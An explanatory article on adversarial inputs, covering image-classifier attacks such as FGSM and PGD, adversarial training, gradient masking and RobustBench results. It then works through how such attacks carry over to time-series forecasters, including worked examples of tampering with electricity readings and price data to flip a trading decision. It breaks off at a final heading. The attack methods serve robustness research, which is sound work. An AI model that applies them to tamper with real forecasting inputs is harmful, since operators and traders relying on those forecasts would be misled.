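# Adversarial inputs to deep learning forecasters, compared with image classifiers

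## Adversarial inputs and why image classifiers fail on them

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output or the output the attacker wants. Most of what researchers know about such inputs comes from image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures, for example with the name of the animal shown. Other neural networks are forecasters, which use past values of one or more series, such as electricity demand or a share price, to predict future values. Researchers began asking more recently whether forecasters fail the way classifiers do, and any answer depends on exactly how classifiers fail.

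### The discovery

Before 2013 it seemed safe to assume that a good classifier behaves smoothly in the close neighbourhood of a picture it gets right. Change the picture by an amount nobody can see, and the label should stay put. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that it often does not. They took an image $x$ with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ give that label:

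$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of two things instead: the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$. (The loss is the number that training drives down. It is low when the network gives the desired label with confidence.)

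The search worked on every image tested, for every network studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified every altered picture in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Two further results in the same paper shaped most later work. The first compares adversarial changes with random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left accuracy at 51%. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. Any claim about an attack needs a random-noise baseline, which is the error that random changes of the same size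 would cause.

The second result is transfer, meaning that an adversarial input built for one model also misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits until one small network misclassified all of them, then tested the same digits on a second network with fewer units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, compared with 0% of digits with somewhat larger random noise. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, at 6.6%. Some of the higher error rates in their results do not come from transfer. One simple linear classifier misread 21.1% of the digits altered to fool another network, but it already misread 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

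### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker knows

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier output it. Most later attacks instead fix a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and do as much harm as possible within it. A budget needs a unit and a norm, the rule for measuring size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single input value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

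An untargeted attack only increases the error, while a targeted attack steers the output to something the attacker chose, like the ostrich. A forecaster has no label to flip, so both goals need restating there. The distinction matters because an untargeted attack can succeed by causing an uninteresting mistake. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a great many classes, an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more telling mistakes, they targeted whichever class the network rated least likely for the picture.

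In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute anything from them, including gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and either queries the model or trains a substitute, creates adversarial inputs for it, and relies on those inputs also fooling the target. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated a black-box attack by printing adversarial images on an office printer and viewing them through a phone's camera, where an image recognition app misclassified a washing machine. In their main experiment, which was white-box, a large fraction of the printed and photographed images still fooled the original network, although the attack did not account for the printer or the camera.

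### Three standard attacks

The search of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so the attack moves every input value by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The attack takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training performs at every step.

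FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original image for the full length of the step. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes small steps and measures again:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it back to the edge of the budget, and keep it within the range of valid pixel values.
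4. Repeat from step 2.

They used steps of one brightness level, and for a budget of 8/255 their rule gives ten rounds.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the attack at a random point inside the budget instead of at the original image, so the attacker can run it many times and keep the worst outcome. To check whether PGD gets stuck, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different places, but the final loss values were all close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it, though the field has more or less adopted it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*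 (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

The extra steps make the attack more effective. Kurakin and colleagues ran their attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a Google image network. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy at a budget of only 2/255. Larger budgets hardly helped until about 32/255, and beyond that the attack was mostly ruining the picture for people too. The iterative attacks fooled the network more often while leaving the picture recognisable. The version aimed at the least likely class made the network misclassify most of the images it had originally classified correctly, even at quite small budgets.

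### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to such small changes because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting.

Take the simplest classifier, one that computes a score $w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and decides by whether the score is positive. An attacker adds a change $\eta$ in which no entry exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. The score moves by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$, and the attacker makes that as large as possible by giving each $\eta_i$ the same sign as its weight. The shift is then

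$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is now the number of input values and $m$ the average absolute weight. The budget limits each entry separately, but the shift grows with the number of entries.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. If the budget is 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and the average absolute weight is 0.01, each input value contributes an average of about 0.00004 to the shift in the score. Together they contribute 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. That is enough to raise a score of −3 to 2.9, so if the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, an invisible change to the image raises the probability from about 5% to about 95%.

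Random noise does little harm because its signs are random, so its contributions to the same sum mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.015 here, instead of $\varepsilon m n$. By choosing the signs, the attacker makes the shift larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 for this image.

The argument assumes that the average weight stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, but a trained model need not behave that way. If the average weight shrank in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, the total shift would not grow. So the formula shows that a high-dimensional linear model can be fragile, but how fragile depends on the weights that training produces.

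Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their components behave almost linearly over short distances because designers wanted networks that are easy to train. The popular rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The group's main evidence was that FGSM works, since the method is exactly optimal for a linear score and would have little reason to succeed on a network that curved sharply within the budget. On a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That budget would be far too large for photographs, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them. On ImageNet,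 a one-step change no bigger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a picture.

Linearity seems to explain how tiny changes can add up, but it explains less about what the worst change looks like when the budget is large. If networks were truly linear within the budget, an attacker would gain nothing from extra steps, yet iterative attacks are clearly stronger. Mądry and colleagues also found that harmful changes line up less and less with the gradient as the budget grows, and that some even point partly against it, which could not happen in a linear model. Theorists have kept looking for other explanations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five from 2018 and 2019 alone.

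### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted is to train the model on adversarial inputs generated during training. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget permits:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

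In practice this means altering each batch of images to fool the current network, training the network on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeating this with the updated network. The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM and cut the error on digits altered by FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network trained with FGSM overfits to the narrow family of changes that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD itself worked better, provided the network was large enough. Small networks predicted the same class for every image. Their large network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, classified 45.8% of the test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Its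 accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

### Gradient masking

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training at first, but most only appeared to work. The attacks above all follow the gradient, so they fail if a defence makes the gradient useless. The model then appears robust, although harmful inputs still exist and another method can find them. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence cleans each image with a non-differentiable filter before classifying it, PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round such filters by using the fact that the cleaned image is close to the original. They ran the filter as usual on the forward pass but ignored it when computing the gradient, which gave a slightly wrong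 gradient that was still good enough for the attack. They examined nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Using the same perturbation budgets that the defences' inventors had chosen, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven, tested on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, still had 47% accuracy.

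Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that anyone can test for:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random search finds harmful inputs where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage.

The results of Mądry and colleagues fit the pattern expected without gradient masking. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and 64.2% under PGD inputs transferred from a separately trained copy. However, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and warned that the five symptoms miss some cases of masking, although their absence had commonly been treated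 as sufficient proof that there was none.

### Where image robustness stands in 2026

These failures led to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings to tune, so a defender cannot choose a weak configuration by accident. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 30 on its ImageNet list at 4/255.

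The table lists an undefended model for comparison, then the most robust model on the CIFAR-10 list from each publication year. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy in any known evaluation at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
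| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The undefended model is as vulnerable as its predecessors were in 2013. The best defended model is almost as accurate as the undefended one on unaltered images, but a barely visible change still lowers its accuracy by 20 points. Progress since 2020 has been slow and has taken a lot of computation. The leading model is a very large network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's own 60,000. No model on the leaderboard dates from after 2024. Defences may have stalled, or researchers may just have stopped submitting them, and we can't tell which from the leaderboard alone.

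Attacked accuracy is also an upper bound, because a better attack than the known ones can only lower it. One entry from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but dropped to 64.20% once the evaluators added inputs transferred from another model, which is the second symptom on the masking list. Mądry and colleagues' model fell much less, from 45.8% in their own test to 44.04% on the leaderboard years later. Some methods give a proof instead of a test result, such as randomized smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Models with such proofs tend to be much less accurate. One verifiably robust model on the CIFAR-10 list has a guaranteed accuracy of 32.24% and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

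ImageNet is harder, and the usual perturbation budget there is half as large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet validation images at a budget of 4/255. Eleven of the less robust models in its supplementary set had accuracies of 69.6% to 79.1% on clean images and 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack. The best ImageNet models presumably do better. Still, the clean accuracies are roughly the same as that of the undefended Inception v3, which Athalye and colleagues measured at 78.0% in 2018.

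## What changes when the output is a forecast instead of a label

A forecaster reads a stretch of past values, called the input window, and outputs a number for each future step up to the forecast horizon $h$. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), Anand and Pappas trained a network that reads one customer's electricity consumption over the past 84 hours and predicts the next 12. If someone tampers with a few of the 84 readings, all 12 predictions may change slightly. A forecast has no label to get wrong, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as a failure.

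### A wrong number instead of a wrong label

A classifier computes a score for each class, and its label changes only when one score overtakes another. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful when the label changes, regardless of how far the scores move. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) contrasts this with regression, the task of predicting a number, in which the attacker tries to move the output as far as possible. Forecasting is one kind of regression.

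Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, show how the attacker's problem changes. For a classifier, as in the original search of 2013, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. For a forecast, hitting a target number $t$ exactly is an unnecessarily strict demand. They replace it with a distance $\phi$ between $t$ and the forecast $f(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input window $x$, and turn the size of the change into a budget:

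$$\min_\delta \phi\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack maximises the forecast's distance from a reference $y$, which may be the true future values or the model's own forecast from clean data. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes both attacks as one problem, maximising $\sigma\,L(f(x+\delta),y)$, where $L$ is the forecasting loss. Setting $\sigma=+1$ pushes the forecast away from $y$, and $\sigma=-1$ pulls it towards $y$.

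The standard image attacks need little change to work on forecasters. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) reports that early work on forecasters kept the procedures and replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with mean squared error. If that error is measured against the model's own forecast for the unperturbed input, both the error and its gradient are zero at that input, so FGSM has no direction to follow. PGD avoids this by starting from a randomly perturbed input.

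Researchers have to choose a threshold to count successful attacks. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to move by at least a preset amount $\theta$. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which predicts numbers from brain recordings, uses the smallest change that pushes the output at least $t$ above its true value. Either rule gives a success rate like the one for classifiers, but the rate depends on the threshold. Almost every useful forecaster fails if $\theta$ is close to zero, and none fails if $\theta$ is large enough. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margins and reports the error under attack instead of a success rate.

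### Measuring the damage

Two error measures recur in the experiments. If $e_1,\dots,e_H$ are the differences between forecast and truth over $H$ steps, the mean absolute error and the root mean square error are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}|e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}e_i^2}$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error (RMSE) both have the units of the series, such as kilowatts, but RMSE is higher when the same total error is concentrated in fewer hours. Suppose a 24-hour forecast was perfect and an attack moves every hour by 2 kW. MAE and RMSE are then both 2 kW. If the attack instead moves only one hour, by 48 kW, MAE is still 2 kW but RMSE is 9.8 kW. The second attack is probably much worse for a grid operator who has to cover the peak hour, even though its MAE is the same.

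Series come in different units, so many comparisons use a ratio. Zhang and colleagues divide the increase in error by the error on clean data, but they warn that this ratio can exaggerate the effect of an attack on an accurate model. For example, a model whose error rises from 0.5 to 1.5 has a ratio of 2, while one whose error rises from 4 to 8 has a ratio of 1, even though the first model is still far more accurate after the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also plot the absolute error at a range of budgets.

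A targeted attack needs a different measure, because an attacker may care only about how close the forecast comes to the target. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) points out that measuring the attacker's success doesn't capture all the harm to the victim, and proposes a robustness score with two parts.

The attacker's knowledge of the truth also matters more than it does with images. An attacker can see the right label for a photograph of a panda but can't know tomorrow's electricity demand. If a forecast is going to be 5 units too high and an attack can shift it by 2, an attacker who knew the future would push it up and make the error 7. An attacker who has to guess the direction makes the error 7 or 3, which averages 5, so the expected MAE doesn't change. The expected squared error rises from 25 to 29, but RMSE only goes from 5 to about 5.4. Experiments that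 use the recorded future as the reference therefore give the attacker an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Zhang and colleagues use the model's clean forecast as the reference for this reason.

None of these measures separates the attacker's skill from ordinary sensitivity to bad data, so tests of forecasters need the random-noise baseline as much as tests of classifiers do. If random changes within the same budget cause nearly as much error as the attack, the forecaster is simply sensitive to noise.

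For a forecast that is a weighted sum of $n$ past values with weights $w_i$, the effects of an attack and of random noise can be compared exactly. An attack that changes each value by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the forecast by up to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Noise that moves each value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random shifts it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, in root mean square. The attack's largest shift is at most $\sqrt n$ times the noise's, and $\sqrt n$ is about 9 for a window of 84 readings and 388 for the ImageNet picture in the linear account of classifiers. If the noise is instead spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, its effect is only 58% as large, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's is 1.7 times as large.

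### The problem of the right answer

An image keeps its label after a small change. That assumption is so natural that papers on classifiers often leave it unstated. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature, which differ in what they compare the new output with:

- the model's old output;
- the truth for the original input;
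- the truth for the changed input.

The definitions agree if the model's original output was correct and the small change to the input doesn't change the true answer. Both conditions usually hold for photographs, but not in general. Diochnos and colleagues found that even for a simple learning problem, the definitions could give significantly different estimates of robustness. They prefer to compare the model's output with the true answer for the changed input, because only that comparison guarantees that the model has made a mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that nobody can usually make this comparison, since changed inputs come without labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a reference classifier in place of the true answer, and doesn't count a change as adversarial if the reference classifier also changes its label.

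Unlike a label, a forecast is hardly ever exactly right to begin with. Changing the input can also change the right answer, because the latest values in the window are often the best evidence about what comes next. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, say that a regression output must change when the input does, and that it's therefore unclear how to adapt defences that guarantee a classifier's output won't change. In their experiments they assume that the true answer stays the same, but they concede in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true".

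Suppose the last reading of electricity demand is 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. If a heatwave has started and people have switched on their air conditioning, the forecast should rise. If someone has tampered with the meter, future demand is unaffected and the forecast should stay the same. The readings may be identical in both cases, and a forecaster that sees only the readings must then give the same forecast. If it has learned to respond to heatwaves, it will also respond to a fake one. For tampering, it makes sense to compare the forecast with the true outcome for the original input, but even a faultless forecaster will sometimes do badly by that measure.

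Counting every change in the output as a failure would favour models that don't respond to their input. Nguyen and Raff note that no attack can succeed against a network that always outputs the same number, but that such a network is useless. They argue that training should ideally penalise only the part of the change that exceeds the change in the true answer. The true function is unknown, so they estimate how much the true answer changes from the training data, using the difference between each example's recorded answer and that of its nearest neighbour.

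Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, make the expected response part of the definition. They pair each change to the input, $T_X$, with the change that the forecast ought to undergo, $T_Y$, and ask for

$$f(T_X(x)) \approx T_Y(f(x))$$

For tampering, $T_Y$ leaves the forecast unchanged. When $k$ new observations arrive, $T_Y$ drops the first $k$ steps of the old forecast, and the remaining steps should agree with the new one. The forecasts in their work are probability distributions, so they measure agreement by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A forecaster is robust at a given input if changes below a chosen size always move the forecast for each step by less than a chosen distance. Someone still has to choose the right $T_Y$, because it would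 be a mistake to require a forecast to stay the same after a surprising but genuine observation.

### Three simple forecasters

If a forecaster always predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, an attacker who raises today's value by $\varepsilon$ also raises the forecast by $\varepsilon$. A strict enough threshold would count this as a successful attack, but the forecaster isn't faulty. For a random walk, a series in which each step is an unpredictable move from the last value, no forecast has a lower expected squared error. A shift of $\varepsilon$ is therefore a reasonable baseline for judging other forecasters.

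Now draw a straight line through the last two values and extend it. The forecast $h$ steps ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h}=x_t+h\,(x_t-x_{t-1})=(h+1)\,x_t-h\,x_{t-1}$$

If the attacker raises $x_t$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowers $x_{t-1}$ by $\varepsilon$, the forecast $h$ steps ahead rises by $(h+1)\varepsilon+h\varepsilon=(2h+1)\varepsilon$, which is $3\varepsilon$ at one step and $49\varepsilon$ at 24 steps. With hourly demand of 1,000 and then 1,010 kW, the forecast for 24 hours ahead is 1,250 kW. Changing each reading by 2 kW (0.2%), to 998 and 1,012 kW, raises the forecast by almost 8%, to 1,348 kW.

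The mean of the last four values, by contrast, gives each value a weight of one quarter, so the forecast moves by at most $\varepsilon$ at any horizon. The table gives the largest shift an attacker can cause and the root mean square shift under random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$.

| Forecaster | Attack, 1 step ahead | Attack, 24 steps ahead | Random noise, 24 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
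| Last value | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Mean of last four values | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.5\varepsilon$ |
| Straight line through last two | $3\varepsilon$ | $49\varepsilon$ | $34.7\varepsilon$ |

The straight line is by far the most vulnerable, but random noise does about 70% as much damage to it as the attack. It has only two inputs, so a random change often has the right signs by chance. Reporting only the figure of $49\varepsilon$ would therefore exaggerate the attacker's contribution.

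The straight line can still be the better forecaster, even under attack. If demand is rising by 10 kW an hour, the last four readings are 980, 990, 1,000 and 1,010 kW, and their mean is 995 kW. Demand 24 hours later will be 1,250 kW, so the mean is wrong by 255 kW without any attack, while the straight line is wrong by 98 kW after the attack above. On a series with no trend, the mean would be the better forecaster.

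Any weighted sum that correctly continues a constant series has weights that add up to 1. The worst-case shift in its forecast is therefore at least $\varepsilon$, and each negative weight increases that shift by twice the weight's size times $\varepsilon$. A forecaster needs negative weights to follow a trend, because it has to subtract older values from newer ones. For small changes to a neural network's inputs, the gradient of the forecast with respect to those inputs acts like the weights. A network that has learned to follow trends tends to have gradients of both signs, so some of its vulnerability comes from following trends correctly.

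### When a forecast leads to a decision

People usually act on forecasts, and the action often depends on whether the forecast is above or below a threshold. Suppose a trader forecasts tomorrow's price by extending the line through the last two closing prices, then buys a share if the forecast is above today's price and sells otherwise. Yesterday's price was 100.00 dollars and today's is 100.02, so the forecast is 100.04 and the trader buys. An attacker who can alter each price by 2 cents changes them to 100.02 and 100.00. The forecast becomes 99.98, and the trader sells.

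The 6-cent change in the forecast barely affected the RMSE but reversed the decision. With this rule, the attacker can reverse the decision whenever the price has moved by less than 4 cents, but never when it has moved by more. The damage depends on how often the forecast falls close to the boundary, which none of the error measures above show.

Like a forecaster, an image classifier is a network that outputs numbers, but a rule then picks the largest. In the linear classifier example, the attack moved a score from −3 to 2.9, and the label became wrong because the score crossed the boundary at zero. Part of the apparent difference between classifiers and forecasters therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures before or after the boundary is applied. Comparing a classifier's accuracy with a forecaster's RMSE mixes a measurement taken after the boundary with one taken directly on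 the network's output.

### The length of the input

In the linear account of adversarial images, the weights determine how fast an attack's effect grows with the number of inputs, $d$. Engineers usually set the initial weights at random with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt d$, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. An attack that changes each input by $\varepsilon$ then adds up $d$ contributions of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ each, so the total grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ rather than $\varepsilon d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of architecture.

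The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so they tested some. They enlarged the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network on each size. This added no new information, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same. But the gradients still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with them. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

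A window of 84 readings has far fewer input values than an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528. If the same rule held for forecasters, the image classifier would be about 42 times as vulnerable as the forecaster at the same $\varepsilon$. It may well not hold, since the proof is for classifiers with a particular kind of layer. The perturbation budgets also differ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used 0.08% of the pixel range in their experiment on picture size, while Nguyen and Raff allowed changes of 0.1 to normalised inputs in their regression tests. Some forecasters also read far more than 84 values. The electricity dataset that Anand and Pappas used covers 321 customers, and a model that read 84 hours from all of them at once would have 26,964 inputs, several times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Recording more often also adds inputs, much as copying pixels does in a picture. A day of temperatures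 contains 24 values if recorded hourly and 1,440 if recorded every minute.

An attacker may not control all of these values. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies image attacks that can change only a limited number of input dimensions. For a weighted sum, only the weights on the values the attacker can alter enter the total. If those values are the most recent readings, which many forecasters rely on heavily, the restriction may offer little protection.

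Linear regression is the one case in which the mathematics is complete. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the worst squared error within a budget $\varepsilon$ is exactly

$$\big(\,|y-x^\top\beta|+\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_q\,\big)^2$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\|\beta\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it is their Euclidean length. The clean error and the attacker's contribution simply add. Here the attacker knows the true value $y$ and can always push in the harmful direction.

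They use this formula to construct a case in which adding clues makes the forecast more accurate but less robust. A quantity $y$ of typical size 1 can be observed only through $m$ weak clues, each equal to $y/\sqrt m$ plus independent noise of about the same size. The best forecast gives every clue a weight of $1/\sqrt m$, which gives a clean RMSE of $1/\sqrt m$. The absolute weights add up to $\sqrt m$. With 100 clues and an attack budget of 0.1, the clean RMSE is 0.1 and the attack can shift the forecast by 1. With 10,000 clues and the same budget, the clean RMSE falls to 0.01, but the possible shift rises to 10.

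The example is a little unfair because the clues shrink as their number grows. With 10,000 clues, a budget of 0.1 is about seven times the typical size of a clue, so it isn't a small change. Ribeiro and Schön show that shrinking the inputs is equivalent to enlarging the budget. If the budget shrinks along with the clues, the possible shift stays at 1. The attack's effect still rises from 10 to 100 times the clean error, so more data makes the model more fragile in relative terms, but the absolute damage doesn't grow.

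The effect of adding inputs can also depend on the norm used to limit the attack. When a linear model has more inputs than training examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest Euclidean length. In one simulation of this situation, adding inputs kept improving accuracy on clean data and made the model more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks but less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. So there is no general answer to whether a longer window makes a forecaster more vulnerable. Even when an $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every value by up to $\varepsilon$, the mean of the last 1,000 values moves by at most $\varepsilon$, just like the mean of the last four.

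### Feeding predictions back as inputs

Many forecasters predict one step, then treat that prediction as an observation when predicting the next. Dang-Nhu and colleagues note that a model may receive the true previous value at each training step but has to use its own output once deployed. The deployed model then works from inputs unlike those it trained on, and errors can spread from one step to the next. Yoon and colleagues discuss this problem, which researchers call exposure bias. The effects of an attack on the original window can spread in the same way.

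When a forecaster feeds each forecast back in as input, the effect of an input change can grow or shrink at each step. If the forecaster multiplies the last value by a constant $a$ at every step, a change of $\varepsilon$ becomes $a^h\varepsilon$ after $h$ steps. At 24 steps this is $3.2\varepsilon$ if $a$ is 1.05 and $0.29\varepsilon$ if $a$ is 0.95. Multiplying the worst cases of the individual steps can greatly overstate the total, because the change that does the most harm at one step may not be the one passed on to the next. The straight-line forecaster, for example, can triple a change in one step, and $3^{24}$ is about 282 billion. But extending the line one step at a time gives the same line, and the true worst case at 24 steps is $49\varepsilon$.

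Anand and Pappas handle all the steps together. A linear forecaster uses a matrix $H$ to turn the input window into the forecasts for every step. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the largest possible shift of the whole forecast is the largest singular value of $H$, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. For 24 steps of the straight-line forecaster, this shift is about 102, or a root mean square of about 21 per step.

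Their forecaster has an encoder, which summarises the window, and a decoder, which produces the forecasts and feeds its own predictions back in. Each has an internal state that a matrix updates at every step. The spectral radius of that matrix is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per step, like $a$ above. Their bound on the attacker's effect grows exponentially with the forecast horizon if the decoder's loop has a spectral radius above 1, and can grow exponentially with the length of the window if the encoder's spectral radius is above 1.

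They checked this by training a simplified linear forecaster on a noisy sine wave. The error under attack increased with both the horizon and the window, but the experiment didn't show exponential growth. When they varied the horizon, the spectral radius of the decoder's loop stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 for exponential growth to show. When they varied the window, the encoder was stable, with a spectral radius between 0.87 and 0.93. Strong instability may also be rare in practice, because a loop that magnifies an attacker's change would tend to magnify ordinary measurement errors too, and training over long horizons should discourage it. Forecasters that output all steps at once have no such loop, but the straight-line example shows that they can still be very sensitive at long horizons.

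### Should forecasters be as fragile as image classifiers?

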